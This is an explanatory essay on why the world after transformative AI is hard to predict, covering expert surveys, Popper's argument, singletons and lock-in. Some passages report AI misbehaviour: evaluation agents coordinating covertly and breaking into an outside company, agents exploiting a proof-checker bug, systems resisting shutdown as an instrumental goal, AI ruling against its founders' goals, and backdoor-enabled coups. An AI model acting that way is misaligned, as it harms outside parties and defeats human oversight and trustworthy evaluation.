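# The end state of transformative AI: why it is hard to specify and how strategists have described the world that might follow

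## Transformative AI, end states and the tools for describing them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers are planning for its arrival, and some try to describe the settled world that might follow. Strategists call this world an end state. Their work borrows from forecasting, military planning and moral philosophy, and authors often use the same word for different things.

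The developers have written little about that world. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind, maps the technical routes from human-level machines to far more capable ones. The researchers note that many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a target for the next decade. They ask where human society will "end up when we come out the other side", but place the question of how thriving humans would fit among advanced AI societies outside their scope, which is fair for a technical paper. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, names a beneficiary without describing a society. The philosopher Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the vision the companies are heading for is "a void". Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling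 with our lives'* that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at or above human level. Authors disagree about where that level lies. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work. It also describes a psychometric definition, which compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 percent on this measure. One system could pass some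 of these tests and fail others, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term. In exercises held in 2024, participants also recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects, whatever its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared those effects to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Modellers have since often taken this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive labour. AI could be transformative without being general. For example, a system that could only do scientific research might remake the economy even if it failed at ordinary office work. AGI might also turn out not to be transformative. Genewein and colleagues allow that it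 might matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, with change slow enough for societies to adapt.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable people in virtually every field, so a program that beats everyone at Go but does nothing else does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher than most, requiring a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

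An intelligence explosion is one route from AGI to superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. As AI systems take over research work, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge it again. But good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects in a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace if it is exactly 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and no other obstacle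 arose, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

Researchers' need for computing power to run experiments may well get in the way, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20 percent chance that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 percent. The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" almost interchangeably. All three terms describe a change in AI and leave open what happens to everybody else. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, given slow experiments, supply chains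 and regulation.

An end state is a lasting arrangement of power, institutions and technology after the transition to transformative AI. A world order is a narrower concept that covers the distribution of power among states, companies and AI systems, and the rules that govern their relations. Every end state includes a world order, but a world order can be temporary. The Cold War order, for example, dissolved after about four decades. An order that forms after AGI could also dissolve. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step, so an arrangement that looked settled after one change might not survive the next.

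### Capability, deployment, society and value

Arguments about the future of AI often fail to separate four questions: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, what kind of society will result, and which possible societies would be good.

Sarma and colleagues separate the first three. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

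The lags between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the lags will be as long for AI. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Once AI has that ability, he gives a 25 percent chance that it would take less than three years before AI actually did half of those jobs, and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten. He declines to give a figure beyond ten years, because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

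The stages do not always arrive in order. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, each assigned to a cybersecurity evaluation in isolation from the others, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal test thus harmed an outside company without any product launch. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to monitor capabilities for safety and security, and to monitor economic effects, which leave more time to respond, for jobs and education.

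Their scheme does not describe an end state. Its last stage is the *onset* of transformation, and a government could date that onset perfectly without knowing anything about where the transformation leads. Sarma and colleagues also decline to prescribe which values a decision-maker should put first, and no measurement of capability or adoption could settle that question. Two people might agree on every fact about a future in which AI does all paid work, yet one might call it liberation and the other the loss of any bargaining power that ordinary people have.

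### What the expert surveys measured

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. It collected answers from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, which the survey labelled "full automation of labour".

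It is tempting to read the 69 years between those dates as the lag between inventing a technology and using it. Sarma and colleagues do so in their summary, where they write that the later estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. The questionnaire contradicts them. Both questions carried the same instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both concerned capability. (Elsewhere in the review Sarma and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of wording, which is closer to the mark. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and sometimes conflated distinct concepts, and this may be a case that their checks missed.)

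Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The wording alone may have changed the answers. Respondents to the occupation question had also just considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation feel more remote. Or some of them may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. In that case, the 2116 figure mixes answers about capability with answers about deployment.

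Smaller changes of wording also mattered. The 50 percent point for all tasks was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and gave them equal weight.

The next edition of the survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, supersedes the 2023 one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives 2042 as the date for every task. The table compares the last three editions, with the first two rows from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

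| Answers collected | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved closer and the gap between them has shrunk, but 56 years between the answers to two such similar questions is still a reason to distrust the exact figures. The newest answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented among the 1,580 respondents, because those companies publish less in the venues the survey sampled from.

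Other forecasts also differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, while sceptics who think it will require radically different methods may put it in the 2050s or later. Alexander, on his own definition, gives a 25 percent chance by 2027 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023.

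### Forecast, scenario, vision and theory of victory

Planners who cannot wait for forecasters to agree can describe the future in other ways. Four kinds of description recur in the literature, and the differences between them can be illustrated with the example of a world in which only two states have superintelligence.

A forecast is a claim about how likely a possible future is or when it will arrive. To use an invented figure, somebody might put a 15 percent chance on exactly two governments controlling superintelligence on 1 January 2040. The forecaster would have to define "controlling" and "superintelligence" precisely enough for a referee to decide on that date whether this had happened. Even then, one outcome could not show that 15 percent was the wrong number. Only a long record of similar forecasts can show whether a person's percentages deserve trust, and nobody has such a record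 for AGI.

A scenario writer usually leaves out the probability and explains how the two-state world could be coherent, including why it has two holders and not one. Chan and colleagues point out that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that a rival who saw this coming might strike or threaten to strike first. A believable scenario with two lasting holders therefore needs something that stops the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. Perhaps the technology spreads across borders as fast as either side develops it, or perhaps it favours defence over attack. Officials can then ask how their alliances or computer networks would fare in such a world without first agreeing on how likely it is. Defence planners prepare for attacks that are plausible and serious even when they think them improbable, and Sarma and colleagues want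 governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way.

A vision describes a world its author thinks is worth having. An advocate of the two-state world might argue that two equal states would spare humanity from a single unchecked government, and might picture both sharing new medicines and leaving smaller countries to write their own laws. Because a vision is not a forecast, a critic would do better to ask what say the people of those smaller countries would have over machines they do not control than to argue that such a world is unlikely. MacAskill draws a related distinction between modelling forwards from the arrival of AGI and reasoning backwards from a future people would feel good about to the ways of missing it.

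A theory of victory describes success and explains how action would bring it about. Suppose one of the two governments defines success as a stable balance with its rival, and argues that mutual inspection of data centres would preserve that balance because each side would see the other attempting a breakthrough in time to respond. A critic could share the goal but reject the theory, arguing that inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can tell what software the chips are running. The other government might see the same balance as a step towards sole control. The two governments could then accept the same scenario, and even the same forecast, while working from incompatible theories of victory.

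Forecasting can still help to test such a theory if the forecaster asks a conditional question. Sarma and colleagues complain that an official who is told only that some event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a course of action would change that chance. For the government that favours inspections, the useful estimates are the chance that the balance lasts with inspectors and the chance that it lasts without them.

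## Why the world after superintelligence is hard to predict

An official can ask whether inspections would prolong a balance of power without knowing what daily life will look like in 2100. Describing the settled world itself is harder, and four arguments suggest that nobody can do it reliably. They concern the growth of knowledge, the difficulty of predicting a superior mind, the order and speed of events, and the effect of forecasts on their readers.

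### Popper on the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that history follows discoverable laws towards a fixed end. He called this belief historicism, and Marxism was his best-known example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lays out the argument from Popper's preface in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
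2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Few people would dispute the first step. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who saw a growing population and a finite supply of resources and predicted mass starvation. He reasoned from the best science of his day, but he could not know what later generations would learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. The first step is even harder to dispute for superintelligence, which people want to build largely because they expect it to make discoveries.

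Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because anyone who could state today what scientists will discover in 2060 would already have made the discovery. He also claimed to have a formal proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the underlying principle as the claim that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. If so, a civilisation full of superintelligent machines could not foresee its own discoveries any more than ours can.

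Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's definition of future knowledge does not show that any such knowledge will exist. Popper defines it as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, so it is trivially true that nobody has any of it yet. The article compares him to a professor who tells his students that they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right, but he has not shown that the exam contains such a question. The article then concedes that unforeseen discoveries have shaped the past and will probably shape the future. For AI, that concession is nearly all a follower of Popper needs. It makes the argument a generalisation from experience rather than a logical proof, but few people doubt that a superintelligence would make discoveries.

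The move from the second step to the third is weaker. People who cannot foresee every discovery may still foresee some, and early in the twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1959) argued that knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, which happens when it meets that society's needs and capabilities. An observer can project trends in those needs and capabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's answer is that a trend is not a law and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper's answer is more convincing here because transformative AI would change exactly those conditions. An economist might project a growing reward for educated labour, but that trend depends on employers needing educated people.

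Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen"), which he thought natural science typically makes, from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and a modern society is none of these. His argument still allows conditional predictions about society, such as "if governments inspect data centres, a secret breakthrough becomes less likely". McDonough would trust an economist to predict the effects of a precisely specified tax cut over the next year, but not over the next fifty. Popper concluded that reformers should make small changes they can correct.

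Physics also sets limits that no discovery is likely to remove. Genewein and colleagues point out that signals cannot travel faster than light, that erasing information takes energy, and that experiments on organisms or economies take place in real time unless somebody can simulate them precisely. But these limits rule out very little that a policymaker cares about. We cannot tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate, because a problem that is impossible to solve perfectly may still have a good enough solution. Provably perfect chess, for example, would require searching a tree of possible games far too large for any machine, yet programs beat human champions by using shortcuts. For many hard problems, the only way to learn how good the best shortcut is may be to find it and run it, which is close to Popper's second premise applied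 to computing.

### Vinge, Yudkowsky and the stronger player

Popper's argument would apply even in a world without AI. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a further obstacle in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought their existing models of the world would stop working once they created it. He called this point the singularity.

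The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used chess to develop the idea into an argument about prediction. If you could always predict a grandmaster's moves, you could play them yourself and do as well as the grandmaster. So if you play much worse than a grandmaster, you cannot reliably predict the grandmaster's moves. A superintelligence would be much better than people in virtually every field, so people could not reliably predict its choices.

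This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to predicting individual moves. A club player watching a beginner play one of the best chess programs can't predict the program's twentieth move, but can be very confident that the program will win. Yudkowsky himself points out that a spectator can be unsure of every step and still be confident about the result.

The bet makes sense only if the club player knows what the program is trying to do. Suppose its programmer has secretly set it to lose as quickly as possible, or to finish the game with both knights in the corners. The player still has good reason to think the program will achieve its goal, but no longer knows what that goal is, and so should not bet. An agent's strength is evidence of how likely it is to reach its goal, but not of what the goal is.

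The world after superintelligence is hard to predict because forecasters don't know what the systems will aim to do. Genewein and colleagues call keeping systems safe and aligned as they move rapidly past human ability a significant open problem. Even solving it would leave forecasters uncertain. If the systems faithfully did what a government wanted, forecasters would still need to know which government, and what it would want after the next election or coup.

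Some predictions about an AI system hold whatever its goal is. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others, have argued that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, just as most chess players want to keep their queen whatever their plan. This is a serious reason to worry about powerful systems with unknown goals, but it does little to describe an end state, because a system that collects computing power might use it for almost anything.

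The chess example also has only one strong player. If two equally matched programs play each other, a spectator who knows their goals and strengths still cannot predict the winner. A world in which several states or companies have comparable superintelligences would be even harder to predict, because the players could also bargain, merge or change the rules. A confident prediction like the one in the chess example is possible only if one agent is far stronger than the rest and people know what it wants.

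### Order and speed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. That pace would be another reason to doubt predictions if the outcome depends on which technologies and institutions arrive first, and if faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

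A forecaster could correctly predict which technologies will be invented and still be wrong about everything that follows, because the outcome can depend on which comes first. For example, one invention might provide a cheap way to design dangerous viruses, and another a cheap way to detect new viruses and vaccinate against them. The first may have little effect if the vaccines already exist, but if it arrives before them, even by a year, it may lead to a catastrophe or to a police state that promises to prevent one. Timing also matters for institutions. Two governments might sign an inspection treaty while neither has a decisive lead, but refuse the same text a few months later.

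Faster change would leave people less time to make decisions. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. If events had moved ten times faster, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours. Some human procedures, such as elections, would not speed up. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, people who vote every four years would see forty years' worth of new technology between elections.

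Sarma and colleagues doubt that the usual advice to governments, to watch how things develop and adjust, can work if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, because officials may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence comes in. Outsiders might also see little of the evidence if AI speeds up research inside a laboratory before the laboratory releases anything.

Rapid growth also magnifies small errors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion in a decade. Without the growth in spending, it grows roughly fourfold a year, or by a factor of about a million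 in a decade. Two forecasts that differ only on whether investors will keep increasing their spending therefore differ by a factor of about ten thousand after ten years.

AI might also speed up correction. Officials could use it to draft treaties, check compliance and test policies in simulation, and a government with such help might get more done in 31 hours than Kennedy's could in thirteen days. But AI seems more likely to speed up analysis than consent, because a treaty also needs legislators and allies who trust it, and better computers do not make people come to trust one another ten times faster.

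Other critics deny that progress will come so fast. Sarma and colleagues describe a school of thought that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligent AI. If that is right, order would still matter, but institutions would have much longer to respond.

### What might slow progress beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence, and pair each with something that might offset it.

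The most familiar obstacle to AI progress is a shortage of data. Developers may run out of good human-written text before the end of the decade. Models can generate more text, but a model trained naively on its own output stops improving or gets worse. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, avoided this problem by searching for better moves than its network first proposed, then training the network on the results. Developers may be able to do something similar with language models, or train them in simulations.

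Money, energy and chips may run short too. Cost may become a major bottleneck if progress comes only from building larger systems, but it may hardly matter if progress comes from better algorithms. Large neural networks may also be the wrong design for going much further. Researchers would then have to invent another, perhaps with help from the networks they already had.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think this may be only a minor obstacle for AI. Training 18 times as many human scientists takes years, but a company with capable artificial researchers could run 18 times as many copies within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This comparison may be too generous, because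 human teams gain a good deal from combining different specialists, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a group of near-identical models can do the same. The copies would also have to wait for their experiments to finish.

A more philosophical obstacle is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, a member of the team. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AI systems have since produced original mathematical proofs, but a proof can be new without containing a new concept, so those results don't settle whether the barrier exists. If it does, machines would have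 to test new concepts against the physical world, and progress could slow to the pace of laboratory science.

Developers also need some way to score systems that are better than any human judge. In one case study, researchers had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents exposed this and eventually organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Training systems on scores like these would reward them for fooling the checker.

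Finally, governments or companies might slow AI down on purpose after an accident or a public backlash, although economic and military rivalry could keep them from doing so.

Genewein and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of this and say that how much each obstacle matters is an open research question. Forecasting the pace of progress therefore requires estimates for all seven obstacles, which nobody can yet supply, and some idea of how the obstacles interact. Deliberate slowdown differs from the other obstacles because people would choose it, and their choice would depend partly on what forecasters had told them.

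### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists call this dependence reflexivity. For example, Marx published a theory of how the internal faults of capitalism would lead to revolution. McDonough observes that capitalists could also read the theory, and they could then change their practices to prevent the revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that an optimistic forecast of AGI attracts money and talent, which may bring AGI closer, while a pessimistic one may reduce investment or make people complacent.

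Reflexivity can sometimes help make the future more predictable. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and he predicted that the trend would continue. Chip makers came to treat his forecast as a timetable because a company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Their trade association used it as a baseline for industry roadmaps. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

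A forecaster can also try to account for how people will react to the forecast. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 40 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and each ten points in a published forecast prompts precautions that cut the chance by five points. Publishing 40 percent would lower the chance to 20 percent and make the forecast wrong, while publishing 27 percent would lower it to about 27 percent and make the forecast right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that some forecast will remain correct after people react to it, as long as the quantity being forecast has upper and lower limits and the reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

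Governments may not react so smoothly. Suppose they ban the riskiest projects if the published figure is 30 percent or more, and otherwise do nothing. The ban cuts the chance to 5 percent, while doing nothing leaves it at 40 percent. Every forecast of 30 percent or more is then too high, and every lower forecast is too low. Even when a consistent forecast exists, forecasters can find it only if they know how people will react, and nobody knows this for AGI. Rivalry makes forecasting even harder. Chip makers all wanted Moore's forecast to come true, but a forecast that one country will reach superintelligence first gives its rivals a reason to stop it.

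### Misses at short range

These arguments mostly concern the distant future, but forecasters have also been wrong about the near future. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have designed benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, to stay difficult for years, and models have come close to the top score within months. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90 percent. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, though it may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would have inflated its score.

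One benchmark proves little, and experts do not always err in the same direction, so a reader cannot simply adjust for their errors. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster, moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's.

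People can misjudge even what AI is doing to their own work. In a trial published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since then, but the result is a reason not to rely on impressions of progress. Forecasters' short-range misses suggest that they have not mastered even narrow, well-defined questions, and success on those may not carry over to vague questions about a whole society decades ahead.

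### How much ignorance follows

Together, the four arguments give good reason to reject any confident, detailed and unconditional account of the end state. To write one, a forecaster would have to foresee discoveries that nobody has made, the goals of agents that do not exist, the order in which inventions arrive and the reactions of everyone who reads the account. Each added detail also makes the whole account less likely to be true.

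Despite these arguments, some outcomes are more likely than others, and people can still predict some things. Physical limits still hold, and conditional predictions remain possible, though with less confidence the further ahead they reach. If one agent became far stronger than all others, an observer who knew its goal could predict the result without predicting the steps. Some arrangements might also be predictable because they would be very hard to undo once in place.

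The economist Tyler Cowen went further in his 2023 essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, arguing that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term or even medium-term results of radical technological change. He gave the printing press as an example and recommended agnosticism about every specific outcome of AI, including human extinction.

Cowen is right about the details. Nobody in Gutenberg's workshop could have predicted the Reformation or the wars that followed it. But some people did foresee the general problem. In the 1480s, some thirty years before Luther's protest, the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's own city, was already censoring printed books. He understood that cheap copies would make it harder for the Church to control what people read. A government today might hope to foresee the effects of superintelligence about that well.

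Cowen also concluded that America should press ahead with AI. Scott Alexander objected that not knowing how a change will turn out is no reason to assume it will turn out well, and called this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Cowen's other reasons were that the relative calm of recent decades was ending with or without AI, that AI would bring immense benefits, and that it might prolong American leadership. But these reasons are predictions about the results of radical technological change. If nobody can make such predictions, Cowen has no better case for pressing ahead than his opponents have for a pause.

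## Which outcomes would last once reached

Some strategists think the transition to transformative AI, like a game of Monopoly, has a predictable kind of ending even if its course is unpredictable. Nobody can predict the dice in Monopoly, but a game played to the end leaves one player with everything, because bankrupt players cannot come back. If many paths through the AI transition lead to a few arrangements that sustain themselves, a forecaster could describe the possible end states without knowing the route. But knowing the rules of Monopoly isn't enough to predict who will win, and the people living in an end state would care a great deal about who had won.

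*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a simple reason to expect society to settle eventually. If society has a fixed 1 percent chance each year of entering an arrangement it will never leave, the chance that it is still unsettled falls to 37 percent after a century and below 1 percent after five centuries. But if the annual chance began at 1 percent and shrank by a fiftieth every year, society would have about a 60 percent chance of never settling. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world in which lasting arrangements had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised in at least one respect. That is true, but if the world had ruled out only permanent dictatorship, for example, a planner would still have to guess almost everything else about it.

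### What makes an arrangement stable

An arrangement lasts if the people and organisations in it cannot gain by leaving, or cannot leave at all. Game theorists call the first case a Nash equilibrium. For example, in a country where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left alone. Prison is an example of the second case, because prisoners would gain by leaving but are locked in.

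Both kinds of stability protect against some changes but not others. In 1967 the Swedish government switched the whole country from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight, which no driver could have done alone. During the Cold War neither superpower could gain by striking first, since the other would retaliate, but the order ended anyway when the Soviet Union broke up from within. So it helps to ask which changes a proposed end state could survive. For example, a constitution might be stable against coups and invasions but still allow voters to amend it.

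New technology can also change what people stand to gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists capabilities that some strategists expect from advanced AI, including a defence against nuclear weapons good enough to undermine the threat of mutual destruction. Such a defence would give one side a reason to attack after decades of mutual deterrence.

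### Singletons and multipolar worlds

A world with one ruler could last because no rival would be left to overturn it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom would also count a moral code that everybody followed and enforced on one another. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

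In a multipolar world, several independent agencies hold power at the top level and none can control the others. The world was multipolar in this sense during the Cold War, although historians usually call it bipolar.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This capability need not lead to a singleton, because a state that has it might decline to use it. States without such an advantage might also form a singleton by treaty.

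Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and international institutions. The trend is weak evidence, because empires have also broken up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. His better argument is that independent powers may be unable to solve some problems, such as arms races. People might want a singleton for that reason, particularly after a catastrophic war.

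The lack of rivals that would make a singleton last would also make its mistakes last. A badly governed country today may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or copy a neighbour's reforms. None of this could happen to a badly governed singleton, because it would have no neighbours or competitors.

Multipolar worlds look harder to sustain, because every power must keep expecting to lose by attacking or cheating, however the technology changes. But they could also become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues imagine independent groups sending colonists into space in different directions, until nobody could ever coordinate them again.

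### The lock-in argument

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the future locked in once a previously open question about it is nearly settled, leaving far fewer possible outcomes. Human extinction and the permanent rule of one set of values both count. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that anyone will build one. Their argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

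The argument begins with the claim that an institution with AGI could store its founders' goals in an artificial mind that had discussed many hard cases with them, and consult that mind whenever a new case came up. People who consult the Bible today, by contrast, cannot ask the people who wrote it about embryo research. Digital storage also allows error correction. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and among five copies about 0.001 percent. Because a fire could destroy every copy in one building, the institution would spread them around the world.

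The institution must then act on those goals. Rulers today rely on officials and soldiers who have aims of their own. AI systems could replace them, if developers had learned to give roughly human-level systems the goals they intended. The goals of a system that keeps learning might still drift, so the institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the tested version, brief each one differently and follow the majority. A very cautious institution might halt all philosophy, to keep its systems away from arguments that could change their goals.

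To last, a dictatorship would also have to outlive its leaders. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems could avoid succession because they do not age and can be replaced from a backup if destroyed. But avoiding succession may matter less than it seems to. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the futurist Anders Sandberg, which suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

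Finally, the institution must defend itself. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume an institution with no serious rival, perhaps one that most of the world's powers set up together. It would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competitor or escaping into space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost perhaps $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. Doing so for every person would have cost about seven times the world's annual output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut the total to about 7 percent of that output. The price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past, so the plan is less fanciful than it looks at 2022 prices.

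### How a lock-in could fail

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and defence, but less confident about keeping the goals of AI systems stable. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, yet in *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

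Amadori and colleagues question whether a state that won a race to superintelligence could remain internally stable. Whoever controlled the system could override the courts, the legislature and the army, so a few insiders might stage a "snap coup", perhaps through a backdoor an engineer had hidden in the software. Automating the security forces would remove soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, but it would also make the controls of those forces far more worth stealing. The risk of a coup is greatest early, before the institution has tested its systems and automated its essential work. A coup at that stage might only change whose goals the institution locked in.

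The founders' goals could also contain mistakes, which error correction would preserve along with everything else. Suppose the founders order their systems to protect democracy, meaning one vote for each person. If people later learn to copy digital minds, a candidate could win an election by making a million copies of herself. The stored mind would have to work out what the founders would have wanted, and two fresh copies of it might disagree. The institution could refuse to consider the question, but it would then preserve its founders' ignorance along with their values. Such mistakes would make a lock-in worse but no shorter. If the AI systems turned out to have quite different goals from the founders', they might rule instead, and their rule could last just as long.

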